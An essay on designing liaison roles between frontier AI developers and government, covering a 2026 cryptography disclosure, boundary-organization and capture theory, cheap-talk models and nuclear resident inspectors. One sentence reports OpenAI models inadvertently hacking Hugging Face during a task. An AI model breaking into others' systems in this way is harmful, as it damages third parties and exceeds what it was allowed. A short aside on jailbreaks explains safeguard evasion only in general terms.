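# Designing liaison roles between frontier AI developers and government decision makers

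## What a liaison between AI developers and government does

A liaison is a person or office that carries information and requests between frontier AI developers and the officials who make decisions about their models. Frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The liaison role is new. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would detect and respond to AI threats to national security, used a scenario in which intelligence officials and developers had met at "some workshops and roundtables" but had not built a strong partnership. Two years later, officials and developers were jointly keeping information secret, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply when part of it became public.

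### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps passwords, messages and payments private on the internet. The companies wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, had "promptly reported" them to the US government and had since consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates. They added that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers.

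AI developers told US officials in the summer that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google reported this to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and eavesdropping agency, and to the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Anthropic had stopped such work by October and Google by November, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

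Everyone else found out over the course of a week, in a confusing order. On Monday 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, which outside cryptographers judged impractical. On Wednesday the NSA and two other US cyber offices said in a statement on the NSA website that AI companies had reported separate discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", though with no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight companies backed the government's guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid and that his agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption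 threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He said that who had made it was a question "for NSA". Late that day NIST (2026), the US agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, published a short notice expressing confidence in the post-quantum standards and naming no vulnerable algorithm.

People who had not been briefed had to guess. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes one cryptographer who worked out the likely target from the algorithms the NSA had flagged in its guidance, and another who passed on what a reliable source had said. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, wrote that the company had been briefed and advised people to assume the worst about the two most common kinds of web encryption. The coordinated statements of 5 December were partly an attempt to clear up the confusion. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026),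 in *The world is not ending*, report that the mixed messages had left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was.

VandeHei thinks the episode looks like "smart, proactive thinking", while Soghoian thinks the wrong agency did the talking and that cryptographers should have been briefed and allowed to speak. They are judging different parts of the job. The private coordination went well, since the companies reported early, the government took the report seriously, and the information stayed secret for months. Public communication went badly because nobody whom outsiders trusted was responsible for telling server operators around the world what they needed to know.

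### What the role is, and where it blurs

A liaison passes facts and requests between AI developers and government, and leaves the decisions to others. The job therefore differs from lobbying, where a company's representative seeks decisions that favour the company; from procurement, where an agency buys a product; and from enforcement, where an official can fine a company or forbid it to act.

In practice the same people often do several of these things at once. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their own models internally, lists what US developers asked of Washington that year under the heading of partnership. OpenAI lobbied to preserve its models' ability to learn from copyrighted material, and it also pitched custom national-security models trained on classified data. An official who hears about a dangerous capability from the team that makes such proposals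 has good reason to wonder whether the team is warning, lobbying or selling.

The boundary between liaison and enforcement moved more in 2026 than the role's other boundaries. According to VandeHei, the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". Reuters could not establish whether the agency's draft rules on AI cryptography research would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the government is right to decide "who sees what when" in this field. He may be right, but the arrangement makes a channel of voluntary reports harder to run. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. A developer that expects its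 next report to bring another halt has a reason to report later, or to look less hard for findings to report.

### What each side sends the other

Companies mostly offer government early knowledge. They can let an outside body evaluate a model before its release, which is called pre-deployment testing. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements of this kind with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and described itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government. Companies can also report incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in late August that OpenAI had conceded it could have reacted sooner. An agency that hears of such a break-in within hours can warn the next target. Companies can also forecast what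 their models will soon be able to do, as they did with encryption over the summer, and share release dates, without which the NSA would struggle to review models before the public gets them.

Leading AI companies promised some of this in 2023, when they pledged to "work toward" sharing information with governments on dangerous capabilities and on "attempts to circumvent safeguards" (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets around them. A government would want to hear about a jailbreak quickly, since whoever finds one can use the model as if it had no safeguards. But the pledge sets no deadline and names no recipient, and companies' later policies did not always supply these details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier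 Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for its commitments on sharing information with peers and government, because the company had not specified what it would share or when.

Governments know things about adversaries that no company can find out alone. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against hidden tampering, proposes a centre through which US agencies would give frontier developers profiles of hostile groups and alerts about attacks in progress, in exchange for the companies' incident reports. The US government's plan for such a centre covers critical industries that use AI but not the companies that develop it.

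Classified test results matter when a company cannot know whether its model's answers are correct. For example, if officials compare a model's answers about nuclear weapons with secret data, they can tell the developer that the answers are too accurate only if someone at the company holds a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified material. In 2025, Anthropic asked the US government to speed up clearances for AI professionals.

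Companies also need to know what the law, or an agency that may soon have legal authority, expects of them. For example, the NSA shared the draft cryptography rules with developers before any announcement. Under those rules, the agency might require clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant code-breaking results. Finally, companies need warning of imminent government decisions, and the warning they got in the December case was inadequate. According to VandeHei, the NSA issued its public alert sooner than even the companies had expected, although all three welcomed the guidance that followed.

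### Why the two sides need someone in between

Only the companies could determine whether the attacks worked, since they had the models, the methods and the researchers. But they could not know whether a foreign service already knew of the same flaws, or which military networks depended on the weak algorithms. They also could not tell a British agency about the flaws through classified channels, or order anyone to replace the algorithms. The US agencies had the secret information and the authority, but they relied on the developers for the core technical work, and wrote that they had reached their assessment of the threat "in consultation with these technology companies".

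In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in production, so publishing them was normal scientific practice. When a flaw does affect live systems, the choice between publishing and withholding it depends on some facts that the developer holds and others that the government holds, and someone has to bring them together.

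A president and a chief executive can agree on commitments. In September 2026, for example, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported, and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded the companies of it on 5 December. But leaders at that level are badly placed to do a liaison's work, such as judging whether a particular attack on a particular algorithm scales, or which engineer should hear about it outside working hours. How much of a private company's work officials ought to see is a harder question. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists it among the open research questions, next to the lessons of earlier public-private partnerships in national-security technology.

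### Capture and irrelevance

One way a liaison can fail is through capture, when an official or body serves the interests of those it is meant to oversee or advise. This usually doesn't take a bribe. It is enough for the liaison to have a stake in what is reported, such as shares, funding, a past employer or a hoped-for job. Someone whose judgement could be swayed by a stake has a conflict of interest, and the usual remedy is recusal, or standing aside from the matter. In a field this small, recusal can remove needed expertise, because the official who owns shares in a developer may also be the only one present who understands its models.

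People can also have a stake in keeping their access. Outside testers often sign a nondisclosure agreement, a contract that forbids them to share what they learn. Companies would show them little without one, but a tester who sees something alarming may then need the company's consent to mention it. Governments can create the same pressure. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details of the December findings have sworn to keep them secret, and they risk losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they talk.

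A liaison may be honest but irrelevant, because decisions are made without it. The Commerce Department's centre, since renamed CAISSI, became somewhat irrelevant within months of declaring itself industry's main contact. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The version in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence. The developers told the centre about their cryptographic progress, but the NSA asked for the pauses and issued the warnings.

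### Four places to put a go-between

Where a liaison works and who pays their salary strongly affect which of these failures is more likely. A government can station its own staff inside companies, as nuclear regulators do at power plants. *AI Emergency Preparedness* noted early discussion of such "embedded auditor" models for AI, in which national-security staff would work alongside developers to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Inspectors on site see problems first-hand, but they may also grow too close to the people they inspect.

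Company employees can also do government work, as Boeing engineers did when they certified parts of aircraft on the aviation regulator's behalf. These employees know the product best, but they also have an obvious stake in the outcome. The NSA's proposed clearances would bring company cryptographers somewhat closer to this arrangement, but would disadvantage the many foreign experts whom US developers employ. Reuters reports that companies would have to seek exemptions for these experts or restrict key research to American staff.

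A third option is an independent body that answers to both sides but belongs to neither. Scholars call some of these bodies boundary organizations. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes a similar role for independent experts from universities and civil society, who would receive the same safety-critical information as participating developers and advise officials on what to ask for. Only developers that contribute information would receive any in return, and commercially sensitive details would go only to the government. The weakness of independent bodies tends to be access, since a company that dislikes their questions can stop answering them.

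Finally, advisers are scientists whom a government consults without giving them any power over companies. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US defence establishment since 1960, and Britain's SAGE advises the government in emergencies. Advisers can be blunt because they have little to lose, but they depend on officials to choose them, ask them the right question and show them the secret material it concerns.

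## Why go-betweens are trusted or captured: the theory

Officials who rely on inspectors, company staff, independent bodies or advisers cannot easily check what they hear. In 1884 the geologist John Wesley Powell told a US congressional commission that lawmakers could not control government research by statute, because researchers had to keep modifying their work as they went. Guston's *Between Politics and Science* (2000) takes Powell's remark as a starting point, because researchers understand how their work is done far better than the people who fund and govern it.

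Guston, a political scientist, analyses this gap with principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. A principal delegates work it cannot do alone to an agent, who usually knows more about the work and may have different goals. Before the appointment, the principal struggles to tell which candidate is suitable, a problem called adverse selection. For example, the people keenest to buy health insurance tend to be those most likely to need it. After the appointment, the principal cannot see everything the agent does, a problem called moral hazard. Fire insurance, for example, gives the owner of a failing building a reason to burn it down.

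Both problems apply to a liaison. The engineers best able to explain a frontier model to officials have often worked for the company that built it, or hope to. Once appointed, a liaison can soften a report, and the official who receives it may be unable to tell. Guston, citing the theorist Stephen Turner, writes that patrons of science who cannot judge the substance of the work rely on personal relations, public assurances and stand-ins for performance such as tidy accounts. An official who cannot follow a model evaluation will probably do the same. Such trust may be well placed, but it does not depend on whether the liaison's reports are right.

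### Boundaries and the bodies that sit on them

Experts and officials also disagree about which questions are technical. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn argued in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) that scientists themselves draw the line between science and everything else, crediting science with whatever characteristics help them in the dispute at hand. He called this boundary-work. One of his examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who competed with clergymen for authority and with engineers for support. Tyndall presented science as practical and grounded in experiment when he argued against the clergy, and as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he argued against the engineers.

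Frontier developers and officials have disputes of the same kind. The discoverers of a new attack on a cipher decide when to publish it if it is a scientific result, but the NSA has a claim to decide if it is a national-security matter. Anthropic treated its July 2026 attacks as science and published them, but it withheld the December findings. The draft NSA rules on cryptography research would again change which findings count as national-security matters.

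People can cooperate without agreeing on where the boundary between them lies. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. Its biologists, amateur collectors, trappers and university administrators wanted different things from it, but they worked together using shared objects such as specimens, maps of California and the standard forms on which trappers recorded their catch. Star and Griesemer called these boundary objects, which are flexible enough to serve each group's purposes but fixed enough for every group to recognise them as the same thing. An AI incident report could work this way, with the developer's engineers using it to fix the fault and officials using it to decide whom to warn.

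Guston (1999), in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, applied these ideas to a whole organisation, the Office of Technology Transfer at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Politicians wanted the research they paid for to lead to useful products, but they could not see whether scientists were trying to produce any. They therefore offered incentives for innovation that they could measure, and the office managed the resulting patents and licences for NIH's own laboratories. A patent is a boundary object because scientists can use it to prove priority or earn money, while politicians can count it as evidence that research is productive. By supplying patents, the office acted as an agent for both scientists and politicians. Guston proposed that many such "boundary organizations" exist.

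Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, set out three criteria for recognising one:

1. It gives people on both sides the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to make and use boundary objects. It may also supply "standardized packages", such as model research agreements, which change how both sides work.
2. People from both sides take part in it, along with professionals who mediate between them.
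3. It stands between politics and science but has a distinct line of accountability to each.

Accountability is the most important of the criteria for a liaison. Guston thinks a boundary organization stays neutral by answering to opposing authorities, each of which would object if the other got its way, rather than by keeping them at a distance. His example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which analysed technical questions for Congress. Democrats and Republicans both sat on its governing board and used its work, so its safest strategy was to produce analysis that either party could use. Although this arrangement kept the office from becoming partisan, a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995, mainly to show that it was cutting spending.

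The evidence that boundary organizations improve policy is thin. Guston and colleagues described their workshop as a "plausibility probe" of five candidate organisations, which is far short of a test, and acknowledged that nobody knew how much blurring of politics and science is productive and how much is destructive. *Disclosure and Licensing of University Inventions* offers some support for the idea of a dual agent, since it found that the views of both faculty and central administrators influence the licensing goals that university technology-transfer offices report. But a lucrative patent pleases nearly everyone, so licensing is an easier case than AI liaison work, where a report that a model is dangerous may please nobody.

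### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*, David Cash and colleagues (2003) asked why decision makers act on some expert knowledge and ignore the rest. They proposed three tests. Credibility is whether the evidence and arguments are technically adequate. Salience is whether the information bears on a decision the user faces. Legitimacy is whether its producers were fair, unbiased and respectful of others' interests and values. Each audience applies the tests for itself, so a liaison can pass all three with officials and fail with companies.

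Raising one of these qualities often lowers another. More testing makes a finding more credible, but results that arrive after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it. In 1993 the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution for both the government and carmakers, and found its research high in quality but lacking in relevance and timeliness. Bringing in more parties can make a process more legitimate but slower. Letting officials choose the questions makes the answers more salient, but outsiders may suspect that the officials also determined the answers.

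The December 2026 disclosure involved a similar trade-off. Keeping the details within a small group prevented leaks, but it reduced credibility because outside cryptographers could not examine the claims. It also reduced legitimacy because most of the people affected had no say. NIST's notice had little salience for server operators because it did not tell them which algorithms to replace.

The quality to favour depends on the decision. An agency that must respond to a break-in within hours can accept a rough report, but one that wants to block a model's release needs evidence that will survive the company's objections. Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010) reviewed agricultural research programmes in *Toward a general theory of boundary work* and concluded that different forms of boundary work need different kinds of support. This is a reason to doubt that one liaison office could do everything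 equally well.

### Objections to the theory

John Parker and Beatrice Crona (2012), in *On Being All Things to All People*, doubted that a boundary organization ever reaches the stable balance Guston described. They studied a university research centre that worked with water managers in Phoenix, Arizona. The centre had to satisfy its university, its funders, academics from several disciplines and the water managers. These groups disagreed about its purpose, including whether it should work within one discipline or across several, and whether it should do long-term research or provide quick answers. The centre also had to balance basic research with applied research, and independence with consultancy. Its staff never resolved these tensions and had to keep renegotiating them.

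The same problem is already visible in AI. A liaison who answers to government may answer to the NSA, the Commerce Department, the White House and Congress, which want different things and do not always talk to one another. Frontier developers are rivals, so a liaison who satisfies one of them may alarm the others. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* raises a related difficulty in international policy, where the relevant actors do not interact as two sides with an organisation between them.

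Guston and his colleagues expected negotiation inside a boundary organisation to continue, and claimed only that the organisation could look stable from outside, so much of Parker and Crona's finding is compatible with their account. Constant renegotiation is still a problem for a liaison office, because it takes up staff time and favours whichever principal is most persistent. A charter that ranks the principals' requests and names someone to settle conflicts between them would probably help.

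A more serious objection is that the theory comes from publicly funded science, where a university hydrologist, for example, gains little if officials underestimate a drought. A frontier developer, however, can lose months of revenue if officials overestimate a danger. Some science advisers try to be an "honest broker", who sets out the options without pushing one, but it is hard to see how a company's own engineer could do this when the company's next model is at stake.

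Commercial interests do not by themselves defeat Guston's theory, because he never assumed that scientists are disinterested. In *Between Politics and Science* he rejects the view that science is the work of an apolitical elite, and he notes that researchers may prefer work that is "personally lucrative". The scientists in his NIH case could also profit from their patents.

The difference in bargaining power is harder to answer. NIH scientists worked for the government, so politicians could change their incentives. Frontier developers have their own money and can stop sharing voluntary information whenever they like. Officials can pressure them in other ways, such as by threatening binding rules, and can offer things they want, such as classified threat intelligence. A boundary organization for AI would need enough of both kinds of leverage to deter developers from leaving. Otherwise it would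 in practice answer to the companies, even if it formally had two principals.

### How capture happens

The economist George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries often want regulation and usually get the kind that suits them. Government can keep out competitors, hold up prices or suppress substitutes, which is worth a great deal to a few firms. The cost falls on millions of people, each of whom loses too little to organise against it. So the firms give politicians votes and money in return for favourable rules. Stigler pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved a new major airline since the board was created in 1938.

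Stigler's account cannot explain all regulation, because much of it plainly hurts the firms it covers. But his account does show that a company's enthusiasm for a liaison office proves little about whether the office serves the public. Established developers could gain from an office that warns them early of new rules and lets them help write requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

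An official can also be captured without receiving any favour, by depending on an industry for information. A regulator that gets all its data from the companies sees the problems they measure, described in their terms. The companies choose which tests to run and which results to send first. The regulator may know this and still avoid a confrontation, because an angry company could send less data next time. The US agencies' assessment of the December findings may well have been right, but few people outside the companies could check it.

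The legal scholar James Kwak described a subtler process in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He argued that regulators can sincerely come to share an industry's view of the world because they tend to adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, and people they know socially. Many financial regulators before the 2008 crisis shared bankers' training and outlook, and needed no bribe to believe that sophisticated banks could manage their own risks.

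All three influences seem likely to be strong in AI. Officials with technical skills often attended the same universities as researchers at frontier developers and have friends in common with them. The researchers earn far more and work on the most admired systems in the field. Selling shares or standing aside from a decision removes an official's financial stake but does not change whom the official admires.

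Cultural capture is hard to prove, because an official who agrees with a company may have heard a good argument. Statistical studies of officials who move between government and industry can detect some effects of career incentives, but they are less suited to measuring admiration for a company. A practical check is whether the official also hears regularly from competent people who disagree with the company, such as academics with their own access to models. An official who still agrees with the company after hearing from these critics is less likely to be captured than one who has never heard from them.

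### How much a biased source can convey

Capture concerns what officials do with information. Economists have also modeled how much information an honest official can expect from a source with different goals. The standard model is in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), and a simple version of it fits a developer and an official well.

Suppose a company finds a flaw in its model. The flaw's severity is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows the number, but the government official responsible for responding does not. The company sends the official a message, and the official then chooses a response, which can be any number. A response below 0 would mean relaxing existing safeguards. The official's loss is the square of the gap between the response and the severity, so the official wants the two to match. The company wants a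 response lower than the severity by a fixed amount, b. If the severity is 0.6 and b is 0.1, the official wants a response of 0.6 and the company wants 0.5. Economists call this cheap talk because messages are free and the official cannot check them.

Exact reporting fails even when the conflict is small. If the official believed every number, a company with a flaw of severity 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the response it wanted. The official would expect this and add 0.1 to every report, so the company would report a lower number still. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that in every equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the company in effect reveals only which of several ranges the severity falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected mistakes in part of the original proof, and the theorem stands.

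The size of the ranges depends on b. At the border between two ranges, the company must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would shift the border in its favour. From the rule for these borders in Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, it follows that each range must be 4b narrower than the one below it in severity. The narrowest range must still have some width, so the number of ranges, N, has to satisfy

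2N(N − 1)b < 1.

When b is 0.01, as many as seven distinct messages are possible. When b is 0.1, at most two are possible, because three would require 1.2 to be less than 1. The two messages are "below 0.7" and "above 0.7", and the official responds at the middle of the reported range, 0.35 or 0.85. A company whose flaw is exactly 0.7 wants a response of 0.6, which is 0.25 from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages, as the theory requires.

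Within each range, the official's average loss is the range's width squared, divided by 12. Weighting each range by how often the severity falls in it gives an overall average loss of (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031. With no communication, the official would always respond at 0.5, and the average loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The two messages reduce the official's typical error, the square root of the average loss, from about 0.29 to about 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1.

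An official should learn more from a company's alarm than from its reassurance. "Above 0.7" narrows the severity to less than a third of the scale, while "below 0.7" leaves more than two thirds of it open. The company would prefer a weak response, so it raises the alarm only when the flaw is serious. When b reaches 0.25, the company can't credibly distinguish even two levels of severity, and the official should ignore a single free message.

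The company also suffers from its own bias. Its average loss equals the official's plus b², so at b = 0.1 it loses 0.041 with two messages. If it could commit in advance to reporting the exact severity, it would lose only 0.01. A developer therefore has a reason to want enforceable reporting duties, as long as it accepts them before it knows what it will have to report.

By the same arithmetic, a captured liaison can help the official when the conflict of interest is small, but does harm when it is large. If the official leaves the decision to a liaison who fully shares the company's preferences, the company has no reason to hide anything. The liaison learns the exact severity and, with b at 0.1, responds 0.1 too weakly every time. The official's average loss is then 0.01, about a third of the loss when a neutral official hears two vague messages. With b at 0.3, the loss is 0.09, which is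 worse than hearing nothing. In practice, officials rarely know how large the conflict is, and they can't rely on a captured liaison to tell them.

### What a neutral mediator adds

*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) adds a neutral third party to the model. The company reports privately to the mediator, who then recommends a response that the official is free to reject. The mediator helps only by adding some randomness to the recommendations. Merely relaying messages, or leaving parts of them out, does not help, because the company could have left out those parts itself.

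In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) use an example from the economist Roger Myerson to show why an unreliable channel can allow communication where a reliable one would not. One player can contact another only by a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in just one of two possible situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation holds. If it does not, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or was never sent. Communication is possible in this game because a missing pigeon reveals less than a deliberate silence would over a reliable channel.

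A mediator can do something similar for the company and the official when b is 0.3, where a single direct message conveys nothing. Under one of the best rules in Goltsman and colleagues' paper, the company tells the mediator whether the severity is above about 0.87. If it is, the mediator recommends a response of 0.7. Otherwise, the mediator recommends 0.7 about 13% of the time and 0.43 the rest of the time. Almost half of the 0.7 recommendations are therefore false alarms, and given those odds, the official's best response to a recommendation of 0.7 is to follow it.

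The false alarms make the company willing to admit a serious flaw. Suppose the flaw has a severity of 0.9 and the company would like a response of 0.6. The official responds at 0.7 if the company admits that the flaw is serious and at 0.43 if it denies this. The company admits it, because 0.7 is closer to the response it wants. If the alarm were always genuine, the official would respond to an admission at 0.93, and the company would deny the problem to get 0.43 instead.

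With the best mediator, the official's average loss is b(1 − b)/3 when b is at most 0.5. At b = 0.3 this is 0.07, compared with 0.083 for no communication. Goltsman and colleagues also found the best rule for an arbitrator whose decision binds the official. In this version of the model, the rule lets the company choose its own response, subject to a minimum of b. The table compares the official's average loss under each arrangement.

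| Conflict (b) | Most messages possible | One direct message | Best mediator | Binding rule with a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.053 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 1 (nothing passes) | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 1 (nothing passes) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The mediator's advantage is largest when the two sides disagree moderately, small when they nearly agree, and absent when they disagree strongly. Direct talk can do better than the table suggests if it goes beyond a single message. Goltsman and colleagues show that two rounds of conversation do as well as the best mediator when b is at most 1/8, and economists know of ways to convey some information directly when b is as high as about 0.35. If a developer and an agency have similar goals, regular meetings may be enough.

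The binding rule does best because the official gives up the freedom to react. When b is 0.1, a company that chooses a response of 0.5 under this rule reveals that the severity is 0.6. An official who could change the response would raise it to 0.6, and the company would then stop choosing honestly. An agency could imitate the rule by setting minimum safeguards and promising not to punish companies for what their choices above the minimum reveal, but that promise would be hard to keep after a frightening report.

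A public body that kept issuing deliberate false alarms would lose its credibility. A more practical lesson is to weaken the link between a company's report and what happens to that company. For example, an intermediary could combine several developers' reports and tell officials about a type of flaw without naming who found it. This differs slightly from the mechanism in the model, and it would not work for a flaw that only one company could have found.

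The claim that a mere relay is useless also assumes that only the company has secrets. Goltsman and colleagues note that when both sides hold private information, a mediator can add value by leaving things out, because only the mediator has seen both reports. AI developers and intelligence agencies are in this situation. A liaison with a security clearance could compare a company's finding with classified intelligence and tell each side only what it needs to act.

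### Where the model falls short

The model assumes that officials cannot verify anything, but real officials can test an AI system themselves, which changes the result a great deal. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if a company can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, a sceptical official will assume the worst about whatever is missing. A company with moderately good results therefore has a reason to show them, and eventually only the company with the worst results gains nothing by disclosing. The argument works only if the official knows what evidence the company could have produced. An agency that has never heard of an internal test cannot draw conclusions from the company's failure to share the results.

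The model also has no penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2009) adds one and finds that more information can get through. A law that punishes false statements to an agency would create such a penalty, and an engineer's reluctance to sign a misleading report would have a similar effect. Vague promises to share information do little, because a company can keep them while saying almost nothing.

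The model also assumes that the company and the official deal with each other only once. In reality, a developer will report on each new AI model, so it has a reputation to protect. But repeated dealing can also make companies less open if an early report brings a halt like the one to Anthropic's cryptography work.

Finally, the official in the model hears from only one source, but Wolitzky describes how a second informed source can help. The official asks each source separately about the severity, believes them if they agree, and otherwise chooses a response that both dislike. Neither source then gains by lying if it expects the other to tell the truth. Wolitzky warns that such a response may not always exist, although a halt for both would be an obvious candidate for two developers that want to keep working. The NSA could make this kind of comparison in 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI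 had found their weaknesses separately. But the method fails if the companies agree on their story first, and by December they were writing joint statements.

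## Government inspectors stationed in companies: nuclear plants and New York banks

Officials depend much less on a company's honesty when they can check its claims themselves, and the most direct way to do that is to work on its premises. Two US agencies have tried this on a large scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has stationed inspectors at power plants since 1978. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), which supervises many of the biggest Wall Street firms for the US central bank, put far more examiners inside those firms after the 2008 financial crisis. In both programmes, the best-documented problems arose after someone on site already had the relevant information.

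### How the nuclear programme works

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, tried out on-site inspectors between 1974 and 1976, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. In *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (1977), Ernst Volgenau, the NRC's head of inspection, recommended full-time inspectors at reactor sites, and the commissioners agreed. Twenty inspectors started in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 hastened the expansion. By July, Stello was asking the commissioners for a full-time inspector for every reactor unit (*Unit Resident Inspectors*, 1979), and by 1981 every operating site had at least one.

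The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls its inspectors stationed at plants resident inspectors. They visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed the problems it recorded. Plant employees can bring them safety complaints, and the inspectors give the agency its first assessment after an incident. In December 2022 the NRC had about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at each power plant and others at fuel factories and construction sites. An early NRC paper described the benefit as less reliance on records, because the resident watches the work and becomes "the NRC expert on how this licensee operates".

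Congress worried that inspectors who dealt with the same employees every day would lose their objectivity, and that one person might not know enough to oversee a whole plant. According to NRC (1999), the agency responded with qualification requirements, a limit on how long an inspector could stay at one site, a stricter code of conduct, frequent contact with supervisors and a second inspector at every operating site.

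Resident inspectors answer to a regional NRC office. *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, an NRC manual chapter issued in March 2025, requires a regional manager to talk to them several times a week, watch them at work once a year where practicable, and judge their objectivity in each annual review. The NRC defines objectivity as being neither partial nor antagonistic towards a company, so managers also ask plant executives how the inspectors behave. Each resident must spend at least a week a year inspecting another site.

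Other rules cover personal ties. The NRC discourages residents from social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff. It also bars certain employees from owning shares in nuclear companies on a list it publishes each year. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, reported that 11 NRC employees had admitted within the past year to holding banned shares. Its completed investigations found no evidence that any of them had worked on matters involving those companies, and ethics officials made them sell the shares. From 1998 until 2025, residents could serve at one plant for at most seven years.

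### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

In February 2002 FirstEnergy shut down the reactor at its Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection. In March it found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head, the six-inch-thick steel lid over the reactor. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten down to a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid would have held for another 2 to 13 months. Its investigators concluded that the corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years.

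Resident inspectors worked at the plant during those years. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, reconstructed what they had known. Unexplained leakage of cooling water had been about 0.06 gallons a minute or less until 1998. After a repair in 1999 it settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, several times the old rate but far below the legal limit of one gallon. Air coolers that had seldom needed cleaning needed it 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Boric acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and rust collected in their filters. A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he showed one of the inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid itself. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO that he would not have thought the condition significant.

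The residents lacked the training to see that these signs pointed to a corroding lid. They told the regional office about conditions at the plant, but the details never reached a specialist who might have recognised the danger. The regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 refuelling had not seen the NRC's own warnings about boric acid corrosion. The post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of two periods of eight months or more, and the regional office was busy with plants that it considered worse. The new reporting rules of 2000 also limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, so a leak within the legal limit did not qualify.

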